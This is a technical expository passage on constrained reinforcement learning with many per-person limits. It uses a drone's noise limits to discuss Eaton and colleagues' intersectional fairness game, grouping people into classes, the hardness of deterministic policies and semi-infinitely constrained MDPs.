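In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) describe the search for Lagrange multipliers as a game. The agent provides benefits such as disaster relief. Each state belongs to one or more groups of people, and any reward the agent earns there counts for all of those groups. The policy should maximise total reward while giving each group an expected reward of at least α.

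As in other primal-dual methods, the learner solves an ordinary MDP in each round. Here the reward includes a bonus for serving groups whose constraints currently have positive Lagrange multipliers. The regulator then looks for groups that receive too little and sets the multipliers for the next round. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of all the learner's policies.

The regulator's prices can't be negative and may sum to at most C. As with the least favourable weights, the harshest response to any one policy is to put all of C on the group furthest below its minimum, or to set all prices to zero if no group is below its minimum. The regulator therefore only needs to find the group furthest below its minimum in each round. The prices spread over several groups only when averaged over many rounds.

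Eaton and colleagues proved that the game leads to an approximate solution if the learner's policy is within ε of the best for the current penalty weights and the regulator's choices are, on average, within κ of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The mixture of the learner's policies and the average weights then form an equilibrium with an error of κ + ε.

C must also exceed the sum of the correct multipliers, or the learner may do better by accepting the penalty than by serving the group. For the drone, that sum is at most H/ζ, or 80 at a slack of 0.25. Suppose the operator sets C to 160 and achieves κ + ε = 0.1, measured in reward per step. Together, the two equilibrium conditions then imply that no limit is exceeded by more than 2 × 0.1/(160 − 80) = 0.0025 per step, or 0.05 per sortie. The mixture could still lose up to 0.2 of reward per step, or 4 of a possible 20 per sortie, so the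 operator would probably want a smaller error.

When the constraints are a list of individuals, the regulator can check everyone. Miryoosefi and Jin's method is essentially this game with such a list. If noise depends only on the zone and noise from five zones reaches each home, checking 10,000 residents takes about 50,000 multiplications, while computing the learner's policy by backward induction takes about 2 million. If the list has no structure, the regulator can't skip anyone, because the person skipped might be the worst off. But the check takes time proportional to m, which is practical for thousands or millions of people.

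The number of rounds doesn't have to grow much either. With multiplicative price updates and a known model, the standard bound gives about 3.6 million rounds to bring every resident's average excess below 0.09 units, compared with 270,000 for a single resident. Computing each policy and predicting its noise takes roughly 4 million operations per round, so the total is about 15 trillion operations, fewer than 100 rounds of the interior-point method would take.

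### Too many groups to list

Checking every constraint becomes impractical when the groups come from combinations of attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, such as being over 65 or working nights, there are more than a billion groups, one for each set of attributes that members must have. Eaton and colleagues want to protect these intersections because a policy can treat older people and night workers well overall while neglecting older night workers.

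Their regulator instead uses a linear optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes one number for each state and returns the group whose numbers have the smallest sum. For a list of individuals, the oracle can be a simple scan, but for structured groups it has to exploit the structure. Eaton and colleagues assume that such an oracle exists, and their method's efficiency depends on this assumption.

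For models with few enough states to list, the regulator uses a method called follow the perturbed leader:

1. Keep a running total of the reward observed in each state.
2. Add a new random number to each total.
3. Ask the oracle for the group with the lowest sum, and give that group the full price C.
4. Run the learner's policy once, pick one step of that run at random, and add its reward to the total for the state where it occurred.

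Without the random numbers, two groups with similar totals could swap places after every round, and the regulator's weights would always be one round behind. The random numbers make its choice less sensitive to the latest observation. They also let the regulator store only S totals, whereas multiplicative updates would require a weight for every group.

With m groups, Eaton and colleagues' theorem requires

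T ≥ max{ 32C²S⁶/κ², (2C²/κ²) · ln(2m/δ) }

rounds. For 100 states, 10,000 groups, C = 160, κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 260 million. The first is about 3 × 10²⁰, a trillion times larger.

The number of groups therefore has no effect on this bound in practice. Since S states have only 2^S subsets, S⁶ outweighs the logarithm of m unless δ is extraordinarily small. The power of S may be too high, because the proof starts from an average regret of √(8S³/T), which seems to require a factor of only S³. Even with S³, the drone-sized example would need about 300 trillion rounds, so at this size the operator would do better to list the groups or use the linear program.

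If every group has the same minimum α, the regulator may not need an oracle. Rewards are never negative, so if older night workers receive at least α, older people as a whole do too. The operator can take the smallest group containing each state. If the family includes all intersections, these groups' constraints imply those of every other non-empty group, and there are at most S of them. The oracle is more useful when larger groups are entitled to more. Eaton and colleagues' framework allows different minimums, but the oracle must then account for them.

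### Telling a billion groups apart

When the state space is so large that keeping a total for every state is impractical, Eaton and colleagues assume that the groups have a small separator set. For any two different groups, this set includes at least one state that belongs to one group but not the other.

Suppose each group requires some subset of d attributes. An imaginary person who has every attribute except night work belongs to a group if and only if the group doesn't require night work. With one such profile for each attribute, knowing which of the d profiles belong to a group is enough to identify it among the 2^d possible groups.

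The regulator adds the d profiles to its recorded observations and gives each a random reward. This perturbs the totals of all the groups without a separate random number for each state or group. The number of rounds is then about

(C²/κ²) · (d^(3/2) · ln m + ln(m/δ))

ignoring constants. With C = 160 and κ = 0.05 as before, 30 attributes give about 35 billion rounds. A 31st attribute doubles the number of groups but adds only about 9% to the number of rounds.

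This version relies on two subroutines. One finds the worst-off group from a list of observations, and the other solves an unconstrained reinforcement learning problem in every round. The reinforcement learning problem can be intractable in the worst case when the state space is large, so the theorem shows only that the constraints add little to its difficulty. This version also requires group membership to be yes or no, so a resident who hears 0.3 units from a neighbouring zone would need a model with partial membership.

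### Fictitious play

For groups without a small separator set, Eaton and colleagues use fictitious play, a method from 1949 in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. The learner computes the best policy for the regulator's average weights so far, and the regulator puts the full weight C on the group that the learner's average policy serves worst. The method is easy to implement and needs no random numbers.

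Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges, but there is no polynomial bound on the number of rounds it needs. According to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), the classical analysis gives an error of order t^(−1/(p+k−2)) after t rounds, where p and k are the numbers of options available to the two players. The drone has 10²⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so the exponent is almost zero and the bound barely shrinks over any practical number of rounds.

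Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Eaton and colleagues mention a counterexample by Daskalakis and Pan, but it requires an adversary to break ties between options. Later in 2025, Wang constructed a game with ten options per player in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first step. Halving the error in that game takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times at Karlin's rate. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero; at t^(−1/20), for example, halving the error would take about a million times as many rounds.

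Eaton and colleagues nevertheless chose fictitious play for their experiment. At each step, an agent moves along an edge of a small network or stays where it is. They built the network by a process that gives more new connections to nodes that already have many, as in many social networks. They divided the nodes into three groups, those with one or two outgoing edges, those with three, and those with more than three. Rewards rise from 0.1 per step in the least connected group to 0.3 in the best connected. Without constraints, the agent goes to a node in the best-connected group and stays there.

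The experiment required each group to receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step, with C = 25. The regulator estimated each group's reward from 500 runs of the learner's policy. After a few rounds, all three groups were above the minimum and stayed there. Higher minimums made the groups' rewards more equal and reduced the total reward.

A rough calculation that ignores travel shows how easy this problem is. The agent has to spend 40% of its time in the first group and 20% in the second, which leaves 40% for the third and lowers its total reward from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. Raising the first group's minimum by 0.001 would move another 1% of the agent's time from the third group to the first, gaining 0.001 but losing 0.003. The net loss is twice the increase in the minimum, so the correct multiplier for the first group is 2. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the second group and zero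 for the third. C has to exceed the sum of these multipliers, which is 2.5, and C = 25 is ten times that.

The experiment shows that fictitious play can work well on a small problem despite its poor worst-case guarantee. It used only three groups, so it can't show how the method scales to thousands of constraints, let alone exponentially many.

### Limits that hold only for the mixture

Like other mixture policies, the one that the game returns meets the limits only on average, and Eaton and colleagues warn that an individual policy in it may badly violate them. For example, if a resident's limit is 1 unit per sortie, a mixture that uses two routes equally often meets it even when one route exposes her to 2 units and the other to none.

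Their proposed fix replaces each violation h with its positive part, max{0, h}, so that serving a group better than required no longer offsets a violation. The effect depends on whether one takes the positive part before or after averaging over the policies. For the resident, the two values of h are 1 and −1. Taking the positive parts first gives an average of 0.5, which correctly registers a violation. Averaging first gives 0, and its positive part is also 0.

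The constraint in Eaton and colleagues' appendix takes the positive part after averaging. They state that it allows exactly the same mixtures as before, so it doesn't rule out the example. The regulator's totals in their modified algorithm do use the positive part of each round's violation, so slack in one round can't cancel a violation in another. But the proof concerns the mixture as a whole and doesn't guarantee that each policy in it meets the limits.

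The modification also needs more data. To estimate the positive part accurately, the regulator has to run each policy at least about T times instead of once, so the total number of runs grows from T to at least T².

An operator who knows the model can turn the mixture into a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures of all its policies and reading off the corresponding policy. This policy chooses at random during the flight instead of before it. Everyone's expected noise stays the same, so the policy meets every limit that the mixture met. But it may not make individual flights any more even. If the two routes separate at the depot, the drone makes the same random choice at its first step.

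If the policies are deterministic, requiring every policy in the mixture to meet all the limits can also reduce the reward or make the problem infeasible. In the town where the drone must hover for 20 steps over 100 occupied zones, any fixed sequence of zones exposes at least one zone to a full unit of noise. No such sequence meets a limit of 0.25 units, although choosing zones at random exposes each zone to only 0.2 units in expectation.

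### Why deterministic policies are harder to compute

Operators may have good reasons to avoid randomisation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. If operators rule out randomisation, solving the linear program is not enough, because the resulting policy may choose randomly among several actions in the same state.

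Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, by showing that the task includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem. That problem asks whether a route can visit every node of a network exactly once and return to its start. Because the task is NP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best deterministic policy would also give one for every problem in NP, including thousands that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

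For example, suppose the drone flies in a network of five zones, and a visit to the starting zone counts for less the later it happens, by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the drone keeps repeating a tour of all five zones, its visits to the start add up to 1/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.44. A four-zone loop gives 2.91, a three-zone loop gives 3.69, and a route that never returns gives 1. Now require the total to lie between 2.4 and 2.5. A deterministic policy, which uses one fixed move in each zone, can meet this requirement only by touring all five zones, so finding a feasible deterministic policy means finding a Hamiltonian cycle. A randomised policy can meet it without one, by following a three-zone loop with probability 0.54 and otherwise taking a route that never returns.

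Only two constraints are enough to create this difficulty. Going from two limits to 10,000 isn't what makes deterministic policies hard to compute.

Budgets that the drone must never exceed during an episode lead to a similar problem. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding the best policy under one such budget is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. With two or more budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Suppose each delivery must pass one of two homes, making a known amount of noise there, and each resident's budget is exactly half of the total noise. The operator then has to divide the deliveries into two groups with equal noise, which is an NP-complete problem. If the limits applied only to expected noise, the operator could meet them by tossing a coin for each delivery.

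Approximation can be much easier. McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a near-optimal deterministic policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. It covers limits on expected cost, limits that must hold with certainty, and budgets that must hold throughout an episode. For expected costs, this settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. But unless P = NP, the hardness result for two budgets rules out any polynomial-time method that always finds a policy respecting several such budgets exactly.

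The hardness results for deterministic policies, unlike the guarantees for linear programs, depend on whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics and says AI is unlikely to settle it soon.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds on the running time of algorithms for other hard problems. Those bounds have lost their support, but NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis.

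The refutation doesn't give the operator a faster way to plan. The new algorithm doesn't improve on the best known time for the Subset Sum problem, about 2^(n/2) for n numbers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Dividing deliveries between two homes is a special case of Subset Sum, so 100 deliveries could still take around 10¹⁵ steps. Even for 3-SAT the gain is theoretical, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

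If the operator objects to unpredictability, a fixed schedule may be enough. In the hovering town, visiting the zones in turn already gave every zone the same total noise. If the operator rotates through five routes that each cover 20 different zones, residents can also know in advance which sorties will be loud. The operator can schedule any mixture policy this way, using its component policies in fixed proportions instead of drawing them at random. The operator then doesn't need to search for a single deterministic policy, provided the limits apply to the average over many sorties.

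## Grouping people into classes

An operator who finds 10,000 separate limits unmanageable could merge residents into classes and give each class one limit. A class constraint limits the average expected cost of the n members of a class G:

(1/n) · Σ Cᵢ(π) ≤ b_G

The average of several cost functions is itself a cost function, so a town with k classes is an ordinary CMDP with k constraints. All the earlier bounds then apply with k in place of m.

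A limit on a class's average allows some members to be far above the limit. A limit on the worst-off member prevents this, but it is equivalent to a separate limit for each member, so it does not reduce the number of constraints.

Operations researchers call this kind of merging row aggregation, because each constraint is a row of the linear program. Zipkin (1980), in *Bounds for Row-Aggregation in Linear Programming*, contrasts it with merging columns, which correspond to the unknowns. One can recover a feasible solution to the full program after merging only columns, but this may be impossible after merging rows.

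### What averaging gains

Grouping helps most when the operator can phone only one resident per sortie. If the operator calls a random member of a class, the expected answer equals the class average, however much the members differ. With 100 classes and the same accuracy as before, the coin formula gives about 205,000 reports per class, or about 20 million in total, compared with 3.2 billion for 10,000 individuals.

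Grouping also reduces the factors of m in the learning bounds. With 100 classes, m falls from 10,000 to 100, so a factor of √m falls from 100 to 10 and the m³ in FlexDOME's constant falls by a factor of a million.

Grouping people into classes cannot reduce the Slater slack ζ if each class limit is the average of its members' limits. Under any policy, the margin of a class is then the average of its members' margins, which is at least as large as the smallest of them. A policy that gives every person a margin of at least ζ therefore also gives every class a margin of at least ζ.

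Grouping can make an infeasible problem easy to solve. Take-off alone puts the resident beside the depot 0.5 units above her limit, so no policy is feasible. If she joins a class with 99 people who each have a margin of 0.5, the class has an average margin of 0.49. As long as the other classes have at least that much, the slack rises from −0.5 to 0.49, even though she hears as much noise as before and is still 0.5 units above her limit.

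In the town where the drone must hover over 100 equally populated zones, grouping people does not increase the slack. Average noise is 0.2 units under every policy, and the drone can already spread it evenly, so the slack is 0.05 whether there is one class or 10,000 separate limits.

### How far a member can be above the average

Let Δ now stand for the largest difference between two members' costs for the same step, state and action. Each member's cost is then always within Δ of the class average c_G. Since the entries of the occupancy measure add up to H,

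Cᵢ(π) − C_G(π) = Σ q(h,s,a) · (cᵢ(h,s,a) − c_G(h,s,a)) ≤ HΔ

A member can therefore exceed the class average by up to HΔ. For the drone, keeping this excess below 0.09 units for every policy requires a Δ of at most 0.0045.

The operator can protect every member by setting the class limit below the strictest member's limit by an amount HΔ. If the class limits had a slack of ζ before this reduction, and HΔ is smaller than ζ, the reduction lowers the reward by at most a fraction HΔ/ζ.

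Another option is to replace the average with the highest cost that any member bears at each step, state and action. A single limit on the expected total of these maxima protects the whole class. This total overstates each member's expected total cost by at most HΔ, and often by less.

### Classes by zone and by age band

In the drone model, everyone in a zone hears the same noise, so Δ is zero when each zone is a class. If each class's limit is the strictest of its residents' limits, 100 class constraints give the same protection as 10,000 separate ones.

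In practice, noise levels differ slightly between homes in the same zone. Suppose they differ by up to 0.02 units per step while the drone is over that zone or an adjoining one. HΔ is then 0.4 units, but a difference that large would require the drone to stay over or next to the zone for the whole sortie. If the drone averages half a step over the zone and three steps over adjoining zones, no resident hears more than 3.5 × 0.02 = 0.07 units above the zone's average.

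Suppose the operator instead uses five age bands, each with 2,000 people spread evenly across the town. When the drone is over one zone, a member who lives there hears one unit of noise and a member across town hears nothing, so Δ is 1. HΔ is then 20, which is the most noise anyone can hear in a sortie.

This bound is nearly exact. If the drone hovers over one zone for all 20 steps, the 100 people below hear 20 units each and up to 400 neighbours hear 6 units each, but the average in every age band is at most 0.44 units. A class limit of 1 would therefore permit every policy, including this one.

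Age could still matter if older residents were more sensitive to noise. The operator could then use 500 classes, one for each combination of zone and age band. A class protects its members well when the same flights disturb all of them to a similar degree.

### Is grouping unavoidable?

The argument that designers have to group people rests on four premises:

1. Thousands of cost functions have too many parameters to learn.
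2. Each person supplies too little data.
3. Thousands of limits leave too little slack.
4. Computing a policy under thousands of limits takes too long.

The number of parameters is a weak reason to group people into classes. If every home has a microphone, or the formula for the noise is known, the amount of data needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of constraints, m.

Computation is rarely a reason to group people either, since one round of an interior-point method takes seconds with 10,000 limits. It becomes a reason when the drone may never exceed a budget within an episode, because each such budget multiplies the number of states. Merging 10,000 of these budgets into three, with ten levels each, leaves 1,000 combinations. But the noise reaching one person could then use up the budget for the whole class.

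Grouping people into classes sometimes increases the slack. In the town where 10,000 people share the drone's service, each person's entitlement leaves a slack ζ of 0.001 units. If 100 classes are each entitled to a share of the total instead, the slack is 0.1, and a bound proportional to 1/ζ² falls 10,000-fold. The operator can still treat individuals fairly by serving the members of each class in turn. It can't do the same with noise, because it can't choose which people under the flight path will hear the drone. When slack is negative, as beside the depot, averaging over a class hides a conflict that the operator could settle openly by changing one resident's limit.

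The strongest reason to group people is lack of data. Suppose each resident will answer only 1,000 calls. By Hoeffding's inequality, the operator can then estimate each person's noise only to within 1.6 units, which is too imprecise to check a limit of 1. A zone of 100 people provides 100,000 reports, enough to estimate its average to within 0.13 units. A member's noise may exceed that average by up to 0.07 units, so the total margin for each person is 0.2 units, compared with 1.6 from that person's reports alone.

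This calculation relies on knowing in advance that neighbours hear similar noise. If residents' costs were unrelated, data would be just as scarce, but a class average would be a poor estimate of any member's cost. Grouping is therefore justified when reports are scarce and independent evidence, such as a map, shows that members' costs are close. Even then, the operator needs only to pool the data and can keep the limits separate.

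### Sharing data between similar people

Research on learning from human preferences faces the same choice between pooling people and treating them separately. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, study users who have each compared pairs of options. To learn one user's preferences, their algorithm adds data from users who appear similar, with a threshold γ that controls how much to pool. The error is at most about

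√d · (1 + γ√N₁) / √λ

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features in a preference, and λ measures how much the pooled data reveal about the least-covered direction of preference. N₁ counts the comparisons from users whose preferences actually differ. A higher threshold brings in more data and raises λ, but it also lets in more of the wrong people. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the method improved on standard k-means clustering by 61%.

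In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare grouping users into classes with using a single policy for everyone or a separate reward model for each user. They simulated 30 users who labelled short clips of walking robots as good or bad, with 50 or 100 labels per user. Their method, PREC, alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains that user's labels and retraining the models. It then trains one policy per class. Three or five classes gave higher average satisfaction than either alternative. Average satisfaction among the worst-off 30% also rose, but an average over nine users doesn't guarantee a minimum for any of them.

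Another reason for grouping, according to Kim and colleagues, is that every policy must be validated before deployment. In the United States, for instance, medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. This reason applies when there are thousands of policies, but not when a single policy has thousands of limits, as with the drone.

Evidence from real people is more limited. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) split 21 annotators of the Reddit summaries into two groups. A single model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while the models for the two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. These gains are small, and all three models were only slightly better than guessing.

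Partial pooling avoids hard boundaries between classes by estimating each person's value as a weighted average of their own data and everyone's. The weight on their own data rises as they supply more. Suppose true noise levels vary between residents with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and each resident's reports vary with a standard deviation of 5 units. After 100 reports, a resident's own average and the town's average get equal weight. If her reports average 3 units and the town's average is 1, her estimate is 2. *PEBS* (2026) applies this idea to raters who use a 0–100 scale differently. For harm limits, the drawback is that partial pooling understates an exceptionally high noise level until the resident has supplied many reports.

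*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) keeps each group's preferences separate but uses everyone's data to learn a shared model of the relevant features. The drone's operator could similarly learn one model of how sound travels and a few numbers for each home, such as the thickness of its windows. Every resident could then keep her own limit.

### Harm to part of a class

Every class can look well treated on average while some people within the classes are harmed. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

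The same can happen with noise. Suppose half the residents on each bank of a river work nights. If the drone causes 2 units of noise for night workers on the north bank and day workers on the south bank, and none for anyone else, the average is 1 unit on each bank and 1 unit for both night workers and day workers.

Kearns and colleagues respond by constraining the intersections of groups as well. With d yes-or-no attributes, the data needed to estimate one quantity for each of the 2^d groups grows only in proportion to d/ε². Checking all the groups is computationally hard in the worst case, but it is equivalent to a learning problem for which practical heuristics often work. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for this check on data from 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes. Eaton and colleagues later extended the approach to reinforcement learning.

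Constraining intersections of groups still doesn't protect individuals. The definition multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and requires the product to be at most γ. If γ is 0.01, a group with 1% of the population can have any gap. To limit the gap for a single resident in a population of 10,000, γ would have to be below 0.0001, and estimating violations that precisely takes 10,000 times as much data as at 0.01.

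Kearns and colleagues argue that one can't demand fairness for every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. This objection is weaker for the drone, which flies over the same people thousands of times, so the operator can estimate each person's expected noise instead of judging a single outcome.

When people appear only once, small groups make harm hard to detect. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) discusses where to stop dividing people, using the example of surveys with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. These make 2,520 combinations, or about four people each in a town of 10,000. If half of all outcomes are bad, four people chosen at random will all have bad outcomes 6% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level could never show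 that a group of four is worse off. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit on detection for groups of different sizes.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a training method that gives little weight to a disparity until it exceeds what chance could explain. This prevents a model from losing accuracy by correcting random noise, but it can also leave real harm to a small group uncorrected. Safe learning methods usually do the opposite and assume that a cost may be as high as is consistent with the data.

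### Group constraints in reinforcement learning

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of caution with group constraints. In its setting, each episode involves one person, such as a loan applicant, from one of k groups. The policy must keep the expected returns of any two groups within ε of each other. Groups may respond differently to the same action. For example, rejecting a loan application may lower the applicant's future creditworthiness in one group but not in another.

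They assume that the learner can observe each person's group and that the group stays fixed during an episode. The learner also needs a starting policy whose largest gap between groups is known to be less than ε. For lending, this could be a policy that grants every loan.

To check a new policy, the learner takes each pair of groups and compares an optimistic estimate for one with a pessimistic estimate for the other, in both directions. Otherwise the method works like the cautious linear program of Liu, Zhou and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses satisfies the fairness constraint.

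For k groups and K episodes, the regret bound has one term that grows as k^(3/2) · √K and another that grows as k⁵ and doesn't depend on K. Going from two groups to 100 multiplies the first term by about 350 and the second by about 300 million. Satija and colleagues attribute a factor of k² in the second term to comparing groups in pairs. Much of the remaining growth comes from treating the group as part of the state, which multiplies the number of states by k.

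In a lending simulation with two groups, the method had almost no violations. A comparison method that treated its estimates as exact had less regret but often violated the constraint. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to several tasks and allows each group its own policy, which isn't possible when a single drone flies over everyone.

Each group's return is an average over its members, so the guarantee, like other class constraints, doesn't protect each individual member. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that requiring equality may also lead the learner to make the better-off groups worse off. For example, a drone could equalise noise between two neighbourhoods by flying more often over the quieter one. Eaton and colleagues instead guarantee each group a minimum return, which gives the learner no reason to lower anyone's reward. A cap on noise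 has the same advantage.

### Who belongs to which class

Averaging can create slack, so an operator who wants more deliveries has an incentive to group noisy homes with many quiet ones. Fixing the classes before measuring noise makes this harder, but the operator then needs other evidence that the members of each class are alike.

An operator can form the classes with standard k-means, which keeps people close to the centre of their class on average. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) tries to cover as many tasks as possible with a few policies. Both objectives can leave a few unusual cases poorly served, and for a harm limit those may be the people who most need protection. Since a member's possible excess is HΔ, the operator should minimise the largest difference within any class and give a separate limit to anyone who fits none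 of them.

Checking classes on the same data used to learn them also makes the classes look more different from each other, and their members more alike, than they would in fresh data. Suppose all residents hear exactly 1 unit of noise, but the estimates of what they hear have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the operator uses these estimates to split residents into a quieter half and a noisier half, the estimated averages are about 0.6 and 1.4.

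In simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), an ordinary statistical test that ignored how the clusters were formed found a difference between identical groups in 85% to 100% of runs. The paper's corrected test calculates how surprising the difference is among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) found that the error can persist even when researchers define the groups on one dataset and test them on another.

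If residents report repeatedly, the operator can avoid this by using half of each resident's reports to assign her to a class and the other half to measure the noise there. This works if the two sets of reports are independent and nobody changes the class assignments after seeing the second set.

But this requires reports from every resident. Thuot, Carpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Active clustering with bandit feedback*, proved that sorting m people into unknown classes takes at least about

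(σ²/g²) · m · log(m/δ)

observations, where σ is the standard deviation of a report and g is the distance between the closest class averages. Their result assumes that everyone in a class has exactly the same average. *Clustering Items through Bandit Feedback* (2025) also has a term proportional to m in its lower bound, for a learner that sees only one feature of one item at a time.

For 10,000 residents, with σ = 5, δ = 0.05 and classes 1 unit apart, the formula gives about 3 million phone calls. Estimating everyone's noise to within 0.09 units takes 3.2 billion, so learned classes can save a great deal of data when they are well separated. If the classes are 0.1 units apart, the number rises to 300 million. In either case, the number of calls grows slightly faster than m, whereas classes taken from a map require no calls to assign residents to them.

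## Infinite families of constraints and constraints checked on a sample of people

An operator can also handle thousands of residents' limits without merging them. One option is to set a limit at every point on the map, which covers whoever lives there. Another is to enforce the limits of a random sample of residents and rely on the resulting policy to meet nearly everyone else's.

### A limit at every point on the map

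Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a continuous set Y. Each point y in Y has its own cost function and its own limit b_y, and the policy must satisfy

C_y(π) ≤ b_y for every y in Y

"Semi-infinite" means that the problem has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. In one example, a ship has to keep pollution below a threshold everywhere in a region, so each point of Y is a place. In an example from the journal version, *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each point of Y is a possible combination of salinity, temperature and currents, and an underwater drone must keep enough battery power to return under any of them.

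The method relies on costs and limits changing gradually. Zhang, Peng and colleagues assume that the costs at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, for every state and action, and that the same holds for the limits.

Suppose the delivery drone's town is a square 3 kilometres wide, so each of its 100 zones is 300 metres wide. Noise falls from 1 unit to 0.3 between one zone and the next, which is about 0.0023 units per metre, so we can take L = 0.0025. Over 20 steps, the expected noise at two points a metre apart differs by at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 units. If the limit is the same everywhere and a policy meets it at one point, the expected noise anywhere within 1.8 metres of that point exceeds the limit by at most 0.09 units. A grid with a point every 3.6 metres therefore covers the whole town, and it has about 694,000 points.

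In general, the number of grid points is about

(HLD/(2ε))^p

where D is the width of Y and p is the number of coordinates needed to describe a point. This expression takes the place of m. It stays the same however many people move into the town, but for 10,000 residents it is much larger than m, so a list of residents is the better choice.

The exponent p is a problem if people differ in more than where they live. If one resident is much more sensitive to noise than her neighbour, the limit jumps between their homes, which violates the smoothness assumption. The operator could make sensitivity a third coordinate, but at the same resolution the grid would grow to about 580 million points. Using the strictest limit in each neighbourhood avoids the need for a third coordinate but reduces the reward somewhat.

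### Adding the worst violation

SI-CRL, the model-based algorithm of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, doesn't need a fixed grid. It estimates the transitions from data and builds a confidence set, much as HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues do. It then solves the extended linear program with a single constraint, looks for the point in Y where the solution exceeds the limit the most, adds that point's constraint and solves the program again. It repeats this process until the solution exceeds no limit by more than a set tolerance.

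A packing argument shows why adding points eventually stops. Each solution meets the limits at every point added so far, and the amount by which it exceeds a limit can grow only gradually with distance from those points. The next point where it violates a limit by more than the tolerance therefore can't be close to any of them. In the town, with a tolerance of 0.09 units, each new point must be more than 1.8 metres from every earlier one. At most about 2.8 million such points fit, four times as many as in the grid.

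Zhang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with p, so in theory the method is no better than a grid. The bound also has a factor of S²A inside the power, which is 100,000 for the drone, but this factor looks avoidable because the entries of an occupancy measure add up to a fixed total. For a finite list of m residents, the method takes at most m rounds, since it never adds the same resident twice.

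The amount of data doesn't depend on Y at all. With a generative model, SI-CRL needs about

S²A²H³/ε²

samples, with H standing for 1/(1−γ) and without constants or logarithms. For the drone at ε = 0.09, this is about a trillion. As with a finite list of known costs, only the transitions need estimating. If the data instead come from a fixed distribution over state-action pairs, the factor S²A² becomes SA/ν, where ν is the probability of the rarest pair that the distribution covers. Sampling all 1,000 pairs equally often gives the same bound as before. If the rarest pair makes up only a millionth of the data, the bound is 1,000 times larger.

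The paper's other algorithm, SI-CPO, is for problems with too many states to list in a table. In each round, it runs the current policy to estimate its costs and searches for the most violated constraint. If the violation is within the tolerance, the algorithm adds the current policy to a "good set" and then adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy to reduce the cost for that constraint. At the end, it returns a random member of the good set.

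SI-CPO needs about H⁶/ε² rounds and H¹⁰/ε⁴ samples if its model can represent good policies accurately. For the drone, that is 8 billion rounds and 160 quadrillion samples. Neither bound contains m or the size of Y, but the number of points a random search must check to find the worst violation again grows exponentially with p. With high probability, no policy in the good set breaks any limit by more than a small amount. This is stronger than the guarantee for an ordinary mixture policy, whose members may break limits badly. The reward guarantee, however, holds only on average over the set.

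### Five constraints or ten thousand

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested both algorithms on a region with several sewage outfalls, only one of which is active at a time. Switching outfalls costs money, and no location may receive too much pollution. When both methods used nine constraints, SI-CRL found a far better policy than a method that used a fixed grid. It also reached a given accuracy in less time, even though it solved many linear programs instead of one, because a solver can quickly update its previous solution when a constraint is added.

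SI-CPO took 0.19 seconds per round when it searched 100 random points, compared with 0.45 seconds for a fixed grid of 1,000. In the ship task, a version with neural networks found a short route that stayed within the pollution thresholds, while using the 1,000-point grid did not.

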